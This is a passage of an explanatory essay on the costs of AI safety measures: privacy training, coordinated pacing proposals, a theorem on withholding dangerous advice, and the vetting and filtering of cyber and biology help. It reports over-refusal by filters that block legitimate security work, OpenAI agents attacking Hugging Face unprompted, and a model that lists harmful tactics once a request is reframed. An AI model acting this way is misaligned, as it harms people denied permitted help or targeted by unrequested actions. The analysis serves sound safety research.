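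Relaxing the privacy guarantee a little may not help much. Sinha and McKenna found diminishing returns unless developers also add data or computing power. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) has a similar result for models trained privately only at the end. On one measure of usefulness, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.926 without privacy, 0.871 with $\varepsilon$ at 3, and 0.874 with $\varepsilon$ at 8.

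Sinha and McKenna expect research to narrow the gap, but it is too early to tell how quickly. No successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by October 2026. Google's *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, still gives that model as its example of private training from scratch.

### What an argument for an inherent cost must show

A good argument must show that the constraint still applies as techniques improve. The calculation about the villages does this by covering every possible training method. The proof about robust image classifiers covers every classifier, but it assumes that an attack can make one class look like another, which may not be true of real photographs. A list of failed attempts is much weaker evidence than either, because the next attempt may succeed.

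The argument also requires showing that no substitute gives the same protection at a lower cost. Developers could train a model on public text in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only for the final stage, but as the VaultGemma Team points out, this leaves the original training data unprotected. Newer training recipes have reduced memorization in the ordinary Gemma models, but without any guarantee. Neither is enough for someone who needs a guarantee that covers all the data. A hospital that only wants to prevent leaks of patients' details has more options, such as keeping its records in a separate database that only its doctors can search.

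The answer therefore depends on why people want the protection. If they require human approval only to prevent harmful actions, a reliable automatic checker might one day do the job faster. But if they want people to make the decisions, no checker can replace human approval, and waiting for it is part of what they are asking for.

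## The view that unavoidable costs must be shared or imposed

People who take the third view want every developer to bear the unavoidable costs, so that only the social cost remains. Their case depends on the protection being worth its social cost and on somebody being able to get all the developers to comply.

### Two firms and one protection

Suppose two firms each sell $100 million of AI services a year, and a safety measure would make their products slightly less useful. If only one firm adopts it, a tenth of that firm's sales go to its rival, leaving it with $90 million against the rival's $110 million. If both adopt it, they still split the market evenly, but each sells $98 million because some customers buy less when the products are less useful.

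The protection also prevents accidents. Suppose each firm that skips it causes an expected loss of 6 million to itself and another 6 million to its rival, since a disaster would damage confidence in the whole industry. After subtracting these losses, the two firms end up with the following amounts, in millions of dollars, with the first firm's amount given first:

| | Second firm adopts | Second firm skips |
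|---|---|---|
| First firm adopts | 98 and 98 | 84 and 104 |
| First firm skips | 104 and 84 | 88 and 88 |

Each firm earns 98 million if both adopt the protection and 88 million if both skip it. But each earns more by skipping it, whatever the other does. If the rival adopts it, skipping brings 104 million instead of 98 million, and if the rival skips it, skipping brings 88 million instead of 84 million. So both skip it. If skipping were certain to bring a fine of more than 6 million, both firms would do better to adopt the protection, and neither would have to pay the fine. Including harm to people outside the industry, which isn't in the table, would strengthen the case for the protection but wouldn't change what either firm chooses.

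Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described this situation in general terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They call it a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the companies can still compete in everything else.

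They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Companies gain a lot if everyone cooperates (98) and lose a lot if nobody does (88). A company that cooperates alone loses little (the 4 million between 88 and 84), and one that cheats on a cooperative rival gains little (the 6 million between 98 and 104). The fifth condition is trust, which would not be enough in this example, because a firm that was certain its rival would cooperate would still earn more by skipping the protection. Something else has to reduce the gain from cheating, such as a fine or the loss of customers who find out.

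Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues asked why they don't cut safety to the minimum. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum to a level most people accept. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers can sometimes do better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes, and in such a market a careful company would lose little even if none of its competitors were careful.

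### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the idea, they asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

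Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown itself in September. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

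- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outsiders, such as the testing organization METR, continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

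Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two steps by definition require partners. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. This applies the relative-cost argument to competition both between companies and between countries.

Amodei also expects some protections to spread without coordination, through the "race to the top" he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-firm example, the firm that adopts the protection would win better engineers, which might make up for its lost sales. This is plausible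 for a practice that engineers admire and that costs little, but less so for one that would take months off a company's lead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants binding rules, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

His November essay therefore sets out five principles for a law:

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
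- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. The government can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company has to accept them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: for the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve future models, except in safety work. An agency could lengthen this waiting period.
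- Pacing: a company may not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no figures.

The law would cover only companies at the frontier. It would leave them liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and it would mostly let individual states set stricter rules.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The question is useful because it separates two kinds of cost. A universal pause would remove the relative cost, which is the worry about authoritarian states, but people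 would still bear the social cost of missing the benefits. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, answered a similar question in a January 2026 interview, which Shapira plays back in *Special Report*. He said he thought he would favour a pause if every company and country joined, but that coordination is hard.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed most of Amodei's principles but thought the plan as a whole was too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is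 serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If that is right, an American law could hold back every American company for about a year before the country lost its lead. That delay could be barely enough by Amodei's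 estimate and would be far too little by Lifland's.

They also disagree about what a law should limit. AI Futures prefers to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, while Amodei prefers capability thresholds. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. A cap would be easier to enforce, since officials would only have to measure computing power, but it would also hold back research that poses no danger.

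### Which steps are voluntary and which are law

In December 2026, most of this is voluntary or exists only on paper.

| Principle | What companies do voluntarily | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Anthropic and OpenAI publish risk reports, and Google sometimes does | A California law, SB 53, covers part of it; no federal law |
| Testing and auditing | The major developers test their models and use outside testers | Amodei proposes a federal duty |
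| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has made the same commitment | Amodei proposes a federal duty |
| Waiting period | Anthropic waits 14 days, as an experiment | Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing by capability | Anthropic has delayed one training run | Amodei proposes thresholds, without figures |

Even the voluntary steps are incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have not received an employee's full access, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading technology companies signed in September, encourages embedded evaluators throughout the industry. The accord is only "morally binding", Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188*, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

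OpenAI published a rival proposal within hours of Amodei's November essay. Diario TI describes OpenAI's proposal as relying on standards that companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for government. Such standards might work if outsiders could see which companies were breaking them and customers cared. Otherwise they have the same weakness as an agreement between the two firms in the table, each of which would gain 6 million by breaking it.

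Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than either company. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

### Objections from business and antitrust law

Smaller firms worry that the rules would protect the companies already at the top. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. That would spare Argil the paperwork, but a firm hoping to reach the frontier would still have to comply once it got there, possibly with far less money than its established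 rivals. The waiting period would probably do less to keep newcomers out, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. A firm still catching up could continue while the leader waited.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies weighing the risks of their own products.

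Other critics suspect that the company would weaken any law it helped to write. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organization, calls Amodei's essay very good but points out that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says advocating his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Until that happens, the company's lobbying seems to be better evidence than its essays of what it will accept.

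Antitrust law is a problem for any agreement among companies. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the possibility that US law would treat joint pacing as collusion to restrict production. Askell and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that antitrust law exists to protect competition that benefits consumers, whereas a race to cut safety harms them. This seems right for an agreement to share test results. An agreement to delay products is harder to defend, because consumers could argue that the companies had conspired to sell them less.

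Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Mowshowitz, the White House accord gave companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards, but a voluntary accord does not change the antitrust statutes. A law imposing the waiting period would avoid this difficulty because companies would not need to make a deal with their rivals.

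### Objections from politics and history

Passing such a law would be hard while the president opposes a slowdown. In September President Trump said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. Supporters can point out that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, but the president can still veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both houses. States can act without him, which is one reason Amodei wants federal law to leave them free to do so. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can move fairly easily, so strict rules in one place may send the work elsewhere.

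China raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Free Beacon argues against an AI treaty by pointing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognized nuclear states when it took effect, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from building their own. This is a serious objection, although four new nuclear states in more than half a century might also count as a partial success. An AI treaty would probably need a better record, because one country that ignored the limits could put all the others at risk.

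Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, complains that opponents of an AI pause keep answering a different proposal from the one its supporters make. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, a supporter repeatedly proposes a pause that America and China could verify and enforce by monitoring each other's data centres. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead if America paused alone. The supporter admits that China might refuse, but thinks it has a strong reason to agree because it is behind in AI.

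So far the two governments have agreed on a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praises the White House for setting it up, but it commits neither side to slow down. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. This would preserve the lead that would allow the US to slow down, but it may make China less willing to cooperate.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection, that technologies tend to stay blocked once societies block them. If he is right, a temporary slowdown could become permanent, and people would keep losing the benefits of AI long after researchers had dealt with the danger. Supporters can respond by deciding in advance when a restriction ends. Alexander's supporter suggests specifying which control schemes would allow development to resume, and would leave existing chatbots running in the meantime. The waiting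 period addresses this objection better than the capability thresholds do, because it ends after a fixed number of days unless an agency extends it. Under the thresholds, a model could stay blocked until officials were convinced it was safe. Hanson's objection is strongest against a permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar propose.

### Whether anyone should stop alone

Without a law or treaty, a developer that thinks the work is dangerous has to decide whether to stop while its rivals continue. If it stopped, it alone would fall behind. Its rivals could still cause the disaster, so stopping would prevent less harm than a general pause.

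In the post "Against SURA", Alexander opposes a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, its supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop whatever their rivals do, that worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries race on. He agrees that a global pause would be best, but thinks it probably won't happen. He expects that many of the futures where things go well will do so because the leading companies took alignment seriously and solved enough of it in time. This fallback is less likely to work if the most worried people and companies have left by then.

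In his reply, Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should work for a global pause while preparing in case that fails, and that the fallback would suffer if every worried person and company stopped. He disagrees with Alexander about what happens when a few more people stop. He thinks someone who quits a leading company and explains why helps to raise the alarm, and he expects this to improve the chances of a global pause. He is less sure about the effect on the fallback, but expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help there too. Alexander thinks the strategy hurts the chances of both. Neither has measured these effects, which would be difficult because one well-known resignation might matter more than a hundred others.

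They also differ on how well the fallback would work. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent, and at a little less than half that if companies and governments carry out a very good version of the fallback. He therefore gives that version about a 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is very uncertain and sees several ways the chance of disaster could exceed 90 per cent. Damaging the fallback to improve the chance of a global pause sacrifices less if the fallback seems unlikely to work.

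The remaining disagreement is moral. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. He allows that the consequences might sometimes justify it, but insists that people who make this choice must admit what they are doing. Alexander judges the matter by the likely consequences, including what rivals will do with the time.

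Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued for conditional unilateral pauses, in which a developer stops alone but only on stated conditions. Lifland's plan has this form, since the United States would pause first and resume if negotiations failed. This condition limits how much the first to stop can lose and gives rivals a reason to join, because refusing would restart the race. It should appeal to someone who shares Alexander's worry about falling behind for nothing. It would not satisfy people who think building such a system is wrong whatever their rivals do, because they would have no reason to resume if the rivals refused.

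## Whether dangerous knowledge can be withheld without withholding useful help

An AI system that can't tell a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner might still find a reply that helps the researcher and is useless to the poisoner. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one simple setting, no system, however capable, can always find such a reply.

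Researchers first asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. They then wrote that a coworker might be trying to upset them and asked what to look out for. This time it listed tactics, such as undermining someone in front of others, that a bully could also use. Finally, they told the model that they didn't know whether the person asking was sincere, and requested a reply that would help only a sincere person. It replied that no answer could do this perfectly, and suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague.

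That advice would barely help a bully, but it may also help a victim less than the list of tactics would. A few examples can't show whether a better reply exists, so Mattsson and colleagues used game theory.

### The theorem

In one model, a defender and an attacker each make one choice at the same time, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the outcome of every combination of choices, but there may be too many options for either to work out the best strategy. The AI system can work it out, but it can't distinguish the attacker from the defender, so the attacker can read anything it tells the defender.

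In a small game of this kind, a guard watches one of three buildings each night and a thief tries to rob one. If the building he picks is unguarded, he gets $3,000 from the museum, $1,000 from the warehouse or $500 from the shed. Otherwise he gets nothing. The guard does best by choosing at random each night, with a three-in-four chance of watching the museum and a one-in-four chance of watching the warehouse. She loses $750 on average if the thief picks either of those buildings, and $500 if he picks the shed. The thief does best by robbing the museum with a one-in-four chance and the warehouse otherwise, which gets him at least $750 on average whichever building she watches.

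That figure of $750 is the value of the game. If $A$ is the table of the defender's payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the defender and the attacker choose their options, the value is

$$v = \max_{p}\,\min_{q}\; p^{\top}Aq = \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\; p^{\top}Aq$$

The defender can guarantee herself at least $v$, and the attacker can prevent her from getting more. In the example, $v$ is −750.

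The theorem states that three conditions can't all hold:

- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
- The AI doesn't know who is asking, and both players can read and understand the same advice.

If the thief reads the guard's plan, he learns that she will watch only the museum and the warehouse. By calculating what each robbery would bring him under that plan, he also learns that the shed isn't worth robbing. He then needs to choose between the other two at random, with odds that give the guard the same result whichever one she watches. If $q$ is his chance of robbing the museum, then $1000(1-q) = 3000q$, so $q$ is one quarter.

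A larger game has more equations, but they are still linear, and in almost all games they have exactly one solution. The hard part is finding out which of the many options each side should use, and the defender's best strategy shows which ones. So an attacker who can calculate at least as well as the defender, and can solve linear equations, can always work out his own best strategy from hers.

Any two of the conditions can hold together, because the AI can advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or say nothing. This is true only if the attacker can't already solve every game by himself, which requires a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computing to be true.

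The conjecture does not fit real attackers well. It implies that solving these games is harder to split among many processors than solving linear equations, but an ordinary computer can do either quickly, so a real attacker with the right software would probably not need the advice.

Mattsson and colleagues also give a version in which the calculation can be too hard for real computers. A defender has resources of different strengths and must divide them between two targets. If she can split them into two groups of equal strength, the attacker should attack the first target two-thirds of the time. If she can't, he should attack each target half the time. No known method can quickly determine in every case whether an equal split exists, but the defender's best strategy reveals the answer. This version is a better argument that public advice can help a real attacker.

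### What the theorem counts as harm

The guard who follows her best plan loses at most $750 a night on average, even if the thief knows the whole plan. By publishing it, she gives up only the chance that he would have wasted a night on the shed. If she had divided her nights equally among the buildings, a thief who always chose the museum would have taken $2,000 a night on average. So public advice can leave a defender much better off than no advice. In the theorem, harm means enabling the attacker to find his best strategy, but that doesn't necessarily leave the defender worse off.

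The first condition is also very demanding, because it requires full help in every game. A system that helps defenders in nearly all games and gives no answer in a few would not meet it, so the theorem doesn't rule such a system out. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that this model makes it hard to say how much helpfulness a developer would have to give up.

The numbers come from a second model, in which the AI knows a fact that the players don't. In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each of two players searches one of them. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both search the same place, each gets 1/2.

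Without advice, the defender expects 1/2. If the AI tells only her where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place and the attacker joins her half the time, so she expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If the AI tells both, they both go to the right place and she is back to 1/2. In this case, the advice has no benefit because the AI doesn't know who is asking.

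In another game, public advice can help the defender as much as private advice. There are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. In A and B, the defender wins if she picks the right action, whatever the attacker does. In C and D, the attacker wins if he picks the right action, whatever she does. With no information, each side has a 1/2 chance of winning. If the AI always announces the situation to both sides, the defender wins in A and B and loses in C and D, so her chance is still 1/2. But if it announces only A and B, and otherwise gives no hint whether the situation is C or D, she always wins in A and B and wins half the time in C and D. Her overall chance is then 3/4, the most she could get with private advice.

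Selective disclosure works there because different facts help the defender and the attacker, whereas in the treasure game the same fact helps both. Whether withholding dangerous knowledge necessarily withholds useful help therefore depends on the subject. Even when a good policy exists, the best one may be too hard to compute.

An AI's silence can also reveal information, at least in games where one side's gain is not always the other's loss. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. An attacker who can't tell makes a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. If the AI announces her strength whenever this would help her, the attacker leaves strong defenders alone, concludes that all the others are weak, and makes a major attack on them. The payoffs are then 3 for a strong defender and −10 for a weak one, an average of −3.5. The AI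 could avoid this by committing to say nothing about anyone's strength. A developer could make such a commitment by setting a fixed rule, provided attackers believe the developer will keep it.

Real conflicts differ from these games in other ways. Most people who ask an AI system about viruses or software flaws are not fighting anyone. Conversations also go on for many turns, which gives a system more evidence about who the user is, though an attacker can behave well until he gets what he wants. The order of events often matters more than in a game where both sides move at once, because a flaw is worth little to an attacker who learns about it after the defender has repaired it.

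The theorem supports the earlier argument that helpful and harmful tasks can need the same skill, but only for public advice in a narrow setting. Developers can either find out who is asking or give everyone less than full help.

### Vetting the users

A developer that can tell defenders from attackers can advise the defenders privately, so the theorem no longer applies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld the model from the public because of its dual-use abilities, but gave it to large companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

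Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. The new organizations had gone about two months without a tool that had found an average of about 200 such flaws per partner. They lost less than that average suggests, because the first partners probably had far more code than most organizations do. Many of the new organizations also use the partners' software, so they benefited from the repairs.

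Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to give its cybersecurity tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks. It was stricter in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers include the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations, Fortune (2026) reports.

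According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), other customers get a version that reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate how to take advantage of a flaw. Defenders use these programs to check that a flaw is real and that a patch has closed it, so the refusal also withholds help with legitimate security work.

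In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to many more defenders and divided access into three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
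| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organization that wants Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. A small testing firm without one of the usual credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic keeps data from most customers in the programme to watch for misuse. It warns that its safeguards may still block work the customer has permission to do.

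Anthropic can reduce some of these drawbacks by hiring more reviewers and building better safeguards that block less permitted work. Others will remain because vetting depends on proof, and some honest people don't have any. A talented researcher who works alone may have no employer to vouch for her, and a firm that opened last month has no track record. If Anthropic accepted weaker proof, it would admit more of these people but also more criminals. Honest people who want to stay anonymous must give up either their anonymity or their access, even if the review takes only a second.

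Mattsson and colleagues point out that an attacker will pose as a defender whenever the advice is worth the effort. So as models become more powerful, developers will probably need to ask for proof that is harder to fake, which will exclude a larger number of honest people.

Vetting also gives the developer power over its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that fails the review, or waits months for it, may lose business to a rival that passed. The developer doesn't bear this cost, so it has little reason to reduce it.

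### Giving people results instead of access

A developer can also give people a model's output without letting them instruct the model. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan its business customers' code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic planned to build the model into other firms' security products in the same way.

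This is a practical counterpart to the game in which the AI announces only A and B. Customers who want patches lose very little. Someone whose work doesn't fit the product, such as a tester who needs to know how several small flaws combine into a serious one, still has to apply for direct access.

The separation isn't perfect either, because a list of flaws is useful to anyone who wants to attack that code. The scans are for code the customer owns, which keeps the list away from most attackers. But anyone can copy open-source code, so a scanning service has to check who is asking, which brings back some of the vetting.

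### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Vetting doesn't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Their developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers wanted the models to know little about subjects related to biological weapons. They tested this with public multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless facts, rather than on truly dangerous knowledge. They had another model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. Their strong filter discarded any training document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version added a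 small classifier in the last stage of training to recheck the flagged documents and restore those that looked harmless. This cut the share of documents lost in that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train a model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the biological questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading, and subjects outside biology.

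Filtering seems to take away almost no useful help, but the tests could hardly have detected the part of the loss that is inherent. To check that the models had kept harmless biology, the researchers used questions from high-school and college courses. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. Leaving them out was reasonable for checking how precise the filter was, but virologists and geneticists are the people most likely to need what it removed. One question that a filtered model should fail is which viruses are good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist needs to know.

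A user can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well when given the summary of a scientific paper containing each answer. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, although an attacker who already has the right paper may not need the model to find the fact. It can be an advantage in a model that runs only on the developer's computers. The researchers suggest that the developer could keep the dual-use facts in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. The virologist would get her answers, but only after she was vetted.

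It is uncertain how well filtering would work for stronger models. The models in this experiment were small, had no training as assistants, and answered only short questions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what it had learned elsewhere.

Filtering is also much better suited to facts than to skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works when the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's ability to attack software to its general strength in programming and reasoning. That strength doesn't come from any small set of documents, so a developer that wanted to filter it out would probably have to give up the model's programming skill. The unavoidable loss of useful help may therefore be modest for narrow areas of biology and very large for cybersecurity.

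### Filtering questions and answers

Most developers leave the knowledge in the model and use a second system to keep it out of the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a successor that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

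| Cost | 2025 filters | 2026 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Conversations affected | 0.38% more refusals | 0.05% flagged |

The figure for added computing power in 2026 comes from Anthropic's summary of the work. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first classifier uses very little computing power and examines internal activity that the model has already computed to write its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on to a second classifier, which uses more. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing power, but this is relative to an intermediate design that used about 50 per cent more than the 2025 filters.

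Mistaken refusals also became rarer. When the researchers tested the 2025 filters on 5,000 ordinary conversations, they found about 19 extra refusals, or 0.38 per cent. The newer filters flagged about 0.05 per cent of conversations when Anthropic ran them on real traffic without blocking anything, and some of those flags may have been correct. The two measurements aren't quite the same, but the improvement is large, and it shows that most of the extra refusals in 2025 could be engineered away.

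An average over all conversations barely reflects the inherent part, however. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an honest researcher asking about a forbidden subject, and the filter blocks every one of them. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, even though these researchers get no help. A better classifier would mistakenly block fewer cooking questions, but it would still block the researchers, because its designers intended it to.

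The burden is heavier in cybersecurity, where a larger share of honest work looks like an attack. Many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often. This in effect replaced one inherent burden with another, since defenders who wanted fewer refusals had to be vetted.

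Developers can also reduce the loss by giving a weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June, it had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. The honest user then loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which may be small for a routine question but large for the difficult ones that made the newer model worth having.

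Mattsson and colleagues discuss giving everyone imperfect advice in this way, and note that competition discourages developers from doing so because customers prefer a model that gives its best answer. They think the safety tax might be acceptable in favourable economic and political circumstances. It should be easier to accept if few customers need the withheld help, as is probably true for biological weapons. It will be harder to accept in cybersecurity where, according to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

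### How long the knowledge has to stay withheld

The total amount of useful help lost also depends on how long the restriction lasts, which in cybersecurity may be fairly short. Anthropic expected in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread to other developers, and it later described the restricted release as time for defenders to find and fix flaws first. Once attackers have equally good models, withholding such models from honest defenders protects hardly anyone. The defenders who were left out will have lost some months of use and been exposed to any flaws that criminals found in their software during that time.

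A head start of a few months would achieve much less in biology than in software, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, while developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes far longer. Developers may therefore have to withhold the most dangerous biological knowledge for many years. Fewer people need that knowledge for honest work, but those who do would have to accept vetting or go without help for as long as the danger lasts.

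## Whether systems that do not pursue goals can do the work of agents

Anthropic's code scanner only suggests fixes, and the customer's own programmers decide which ones to make. If developers built only non-agentic systems, AI in every field would work this way, giving advice and leaving people to carry it out. The usefulness lost to this protection depends on how much of an agent's value people can recover by acting on the advice themselves, and on whether a system that never acts can become as capable as one that does.

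### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed building "tool AI" instead of agents. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk.

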